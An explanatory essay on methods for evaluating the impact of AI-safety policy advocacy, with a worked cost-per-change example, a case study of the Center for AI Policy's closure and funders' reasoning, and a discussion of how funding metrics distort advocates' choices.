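John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for programmes that cannot be tested by experiment. The evaluator first decides what the funder needs to know and how certain the answer has to be. The evaluator then writes out the chain from the group's work to the result, with the assumptions at each link and anything else that might have produced the same result. For a duty to report AI incidents, the chain might run from a briefing to a legislator's aide, then to the sponsor's draft, and then through committee. Next, the evaluator collects the existing evidence for each link, drafts an account of the group's contribution, gathers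 more evidence where the account is weakest, and revises it.

At a rough guess, this method might take two to four weeks for one campaign, and less if the group wrote down the causal chain beforehand. Its main weakness is that people may accept a plausible chain without seriously testing the alternatives. For example, an aide may have read the briefing after the sponsor had already chosen the duty. The method can make it reasonable to believe that a group contributed, but it doesn't estimate how much.

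Outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed, starts from the results. After agreeing on the questions with the funder, the evaluator reads reports and press coverage and drafts short statements of who changed what, when, and how the group may have contributed. The group's staff correct these statements and add to them. Independent people then check some or all of them, and the evaluator sorts and interprets the results to answer the agreed questions.

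Outcome harvesting suits a record of several years because it can pick up results that nobody planned, including harmful ones. A harvest could take a month or more of the evaluator's time and several days of the staff's. Staff may remember victories better than embarrassments. A campaign that changed nothing produces no outcome to harvest, so the evaluator needs a separate list of everything the group tried, preferably from its budgets.

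In the philosopher Michael Scriven's general elimination method, the evaluator lists every plausible cause of a change and the traces each would normally leave, then rules out the causes whose traces are missing. This is similar to the hoop tests used in process tracing. The method can be quick when the list is short and the records are open. When records are private, the evaluator may rule out the true cause because its traces are hidden. Several causes can also remain, and the method provides no way to divide the credit among them.

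Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, starts from a charity's own account of its role and tries to confirm or refute it with written sources and independent referees. It ranks referees by knowledge and motive. The best are well-informed people with a reason to play down the charity's role, such as rivals. Next come officials who worked on the policy and have no reason to mislead, then the charity's campaign partners, and then people who know less.

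A rival's confirmation that an organisation had influence is much stronger evidence than a rival's denial, because confirming it goes against the rival's interest. Officials are less neutral than they seem, because they may flatter advocates they expect to meet again.

Founders Pledge spends about 20 days on each organisation it eventually recommends, according to *Our approach to charity*. It rejects a simple count of wins and losses because most advocacy campaigns make a policy happen sooner rather than create one that would never have existed, and because a later government may repeal the policy. It also considers past success an unreliable guide to the future, since success depends on brief political openings, and values it mainly as a sign that the organisation is competent.

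Twenty days is not much time to check ten campaigns, so the quality of the answer depends on which ones the researchers examine. Checking both wins and two losses drawn at random would tell them more than checking four cases chosen by the charity. Even a careful check can leave a wide range of estimates. Clean Air Task Force's *Rated Top Climate Charity by Founders Pledge* reports the 2018 estimate that a donation would avert a tonne of carbon dioxide for between $0.10 and $1. A critic pointed out that several inputs were subjective and that the estimate seemed to rely heavily on the charity's own view of how much sooner rules came because of its work.

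A funder can also hire outsiders to evaluate its choices. Beldon Fund's *Evaluating Impact* lists anonymous surveys of grantees and applicants, and an outside evaluation of the fund's strategies based on confidential interviews. Grantees depend on the funder for money, so they are more likely to be frank with an outsider who promises confidentiality.

### Ten campaigns, two wins

Suppose a group ran ten campaigns at $300,000 each, or $3 million in total. Two succeeded. A state passed an incident-reporting law, and a company published a safety policy. After checking documents and consulting referees, an evaluator estimates a 0.1 to 0.4 chance that the law depended on the group and a 0.05 to 0.2 chance that the company's policy did. Adding these gives an expected total of 0.15 to 0.6 changes caused by the group.

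One of the losses may have provoked opponents who then defeated another group's bill, which could subtract as much as 0.05 of a change. Another may have led a governor to appoint an expert panel whose report helped produce a later law, which could add as much as 0.2.

| Method | Cost counted | Changes credited | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins alone, with full credit | $0.6 million | 2 | $0.3 million |
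| Wins alone, with estimated contribution | $0.6 million | 0.15–0.6 | $1–4 million |
| All ten campaigns, with estimated contribution | $3 million | 0.15–0.6 | $5–20 million |
| All ten, including side effects of losses | $3 million | 0.1–0.8 | $3.75–30 million |

The first row is roughly what an annual report would imply. Counting only the group's contribution and including the cost of its failures makes each change 17 to 67 times more expensive. That might still be good value if the law prevents even one serious incident, so the higher figure alone is not a reason to stop funding the group.

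When contributions are estimated as ranges, it is safer to average the contributions and then divide the total cost by the result than to average the costs per change. If the truth lies in the middle of each range for the two wins, the group caused 0.375 changes, at a cost of $8 million each. Averaging $5 million and $20 million would give $12.5 million, which is too high.

An evaluator can also credit the group for a near miss. Suppose the group raised a bill's chance of passing from 0.1 to 0.3, and the bill lost narrowly. The group contributed 0.2 whether or not the bill passed. The evaluator could add up these gains for all ten campaigns instead of crediting only the wins. The two methods agree on average if the group's work never causes a bill to fail that would otherwise have passed. A bill like this would pass 30% of the time, and two thirds of those successes would have needed the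 group, which also gives 0.2.

Adding up the gains reduces the effect of luck, which matters a lot when there are only ten campaigns. But somebody has to estimate the odds of each lost campaign, and a group is likely to describe its own defeats as close. SB 1047, which passed the legislature before it was vetoed, was much more plausibly a close defeat than a bill that died without a hearing. Adding the totals from the two methods together would count the same influence twice.

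### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for strong federal AI safety laws, closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. A former employee later wrote that nobody really knew whether the work had an impact.

The group's executive director blamed the way AI safety funders made decisions. He argued that they judged governance grants by intuition, without written scoring criteria, and sent rejection letters with no scores or benchmarks. He had previously helped run competitions for homelessness funding, in which independent judges awarded points for stated results and the organisers published the scores. He thought written criteria would make funders decide what they valued and would expose their biases, including what he saw as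 a preference for research over advocacy. He also thought applicants would then know what a funder expected before hiring anyone.

The funders said no for several reasons. Open Philanthropy told the group that its likely counterfactual impact fell below the bar for lobbying organisations, which is especially high because tax rules make donations to them scarce. It also doubted the group's political skill. Longview Philanthropy said there were more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for. One grant-maker had come to think that cost-effectiveness was too difficult to estimate reliably, leaving only qualitative best guesses. Another feared that groups would chase published targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff.

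The director replied that funders could score the quality of meetings as well as the number, and that grant-makers need not follow a score but could write down why they disagreed. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and the director gave examples of foundations that publish them.

Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness. Reviewers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold. The charge that funders had no written criteria was therefore too broad. The stronger complaint is that neither funder told applicants how reviewers weighed these considerations or what a good score required.

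It is also unclear whether formal scoring would have saved the group. The former employee reported that people familiar with the funding decisions blamed the group's own mistakes, above all hiring too quickly. Disagreements over strategy contributed to the early departure of two founding team members. Funders using a rubric might still have refused the group, but explained why more clearly.

The comparison with homelessness services is weak because an evaluator can count the people who slept in a bed. Teles and Schmitt would probably have accepted the funders' reliance on judgement, but they wanted it to come from people who knew the politics well. The director's other main complaint was that few of the grant-makers had worked in politics. One reviewer for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the group earlier, told it that they were not a Washington insider and had mainly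 deferred to people who were. If several funders consulted the same few insiders, one person's opinion could look like agreement among funders.

Writing down reasons and forecasts would be a reasonable compromise, since it takes little effort and does not require a perfect measure of success. Longview says the grants it recommends come with numerical predictions. Making similar predictions for rejected applicants would help it find out whether it was turning down the wrong groups. Some evidence would still be missing, because a group that closes for lack of money has no later record to compare with the forecast.

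### How measures change behaviour

Any measure of impact that affects funding will also affect what groups do. If a funder counts press mentions, a campaigner who organises an open letter can collect hundreds, while an adviser who gets a dangerous exemption removed from a bill may have none. The adviser could raise the count by talking to journalists, but might lose officials' trust by doing so. Groups that depend on this funder would gradually move from advising officials to public campaigning, even where advising was more effective.

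Counting adopted wording has a different bias, the one behind Alfour's objection to CeSIA's citation count: it favours requests that officials already find acceptable. Suppose a group can make one of two requests:

| Request | Chance of adoption without the group | Chance with the group | Group's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish a safety summary | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Companies hire an outside evaluator | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

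The first request, for the summary, will be adopted 4.5 times as often as the second, although the group contributes less to its adoption. A sensible group whose grant depended on its number of adoptions would ask for the summary every time, which would improve its record but reduce its influence.

Counts of meetings, supportive lawmakers and endorsed bills are also flawed measures of influence, because a group can raise them by meeting people who already agree with it or by endorsing a bill shortly before it passes. GiveWell has published better questions for people assessing political advocacy charities. Which policy changes does the charity claim credit for, and what was its role? Which groups oppose its current aims, and what are their arguments? If a charity says that nobody opposes its aims, GiveWell advises donors to ask why.

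A funder could reduce the bias further by comparing each result with a forecast of what would have happened without the group. Someone outside the group should write the forecast before the campaign begins, because the group would get more credit for a success if it had predicted failure. The funder should keep the forecast with the group's budget so that lost campaigns stay in the record. In the example, the evaluator requirement would then earn the group more credit than the safety summary.
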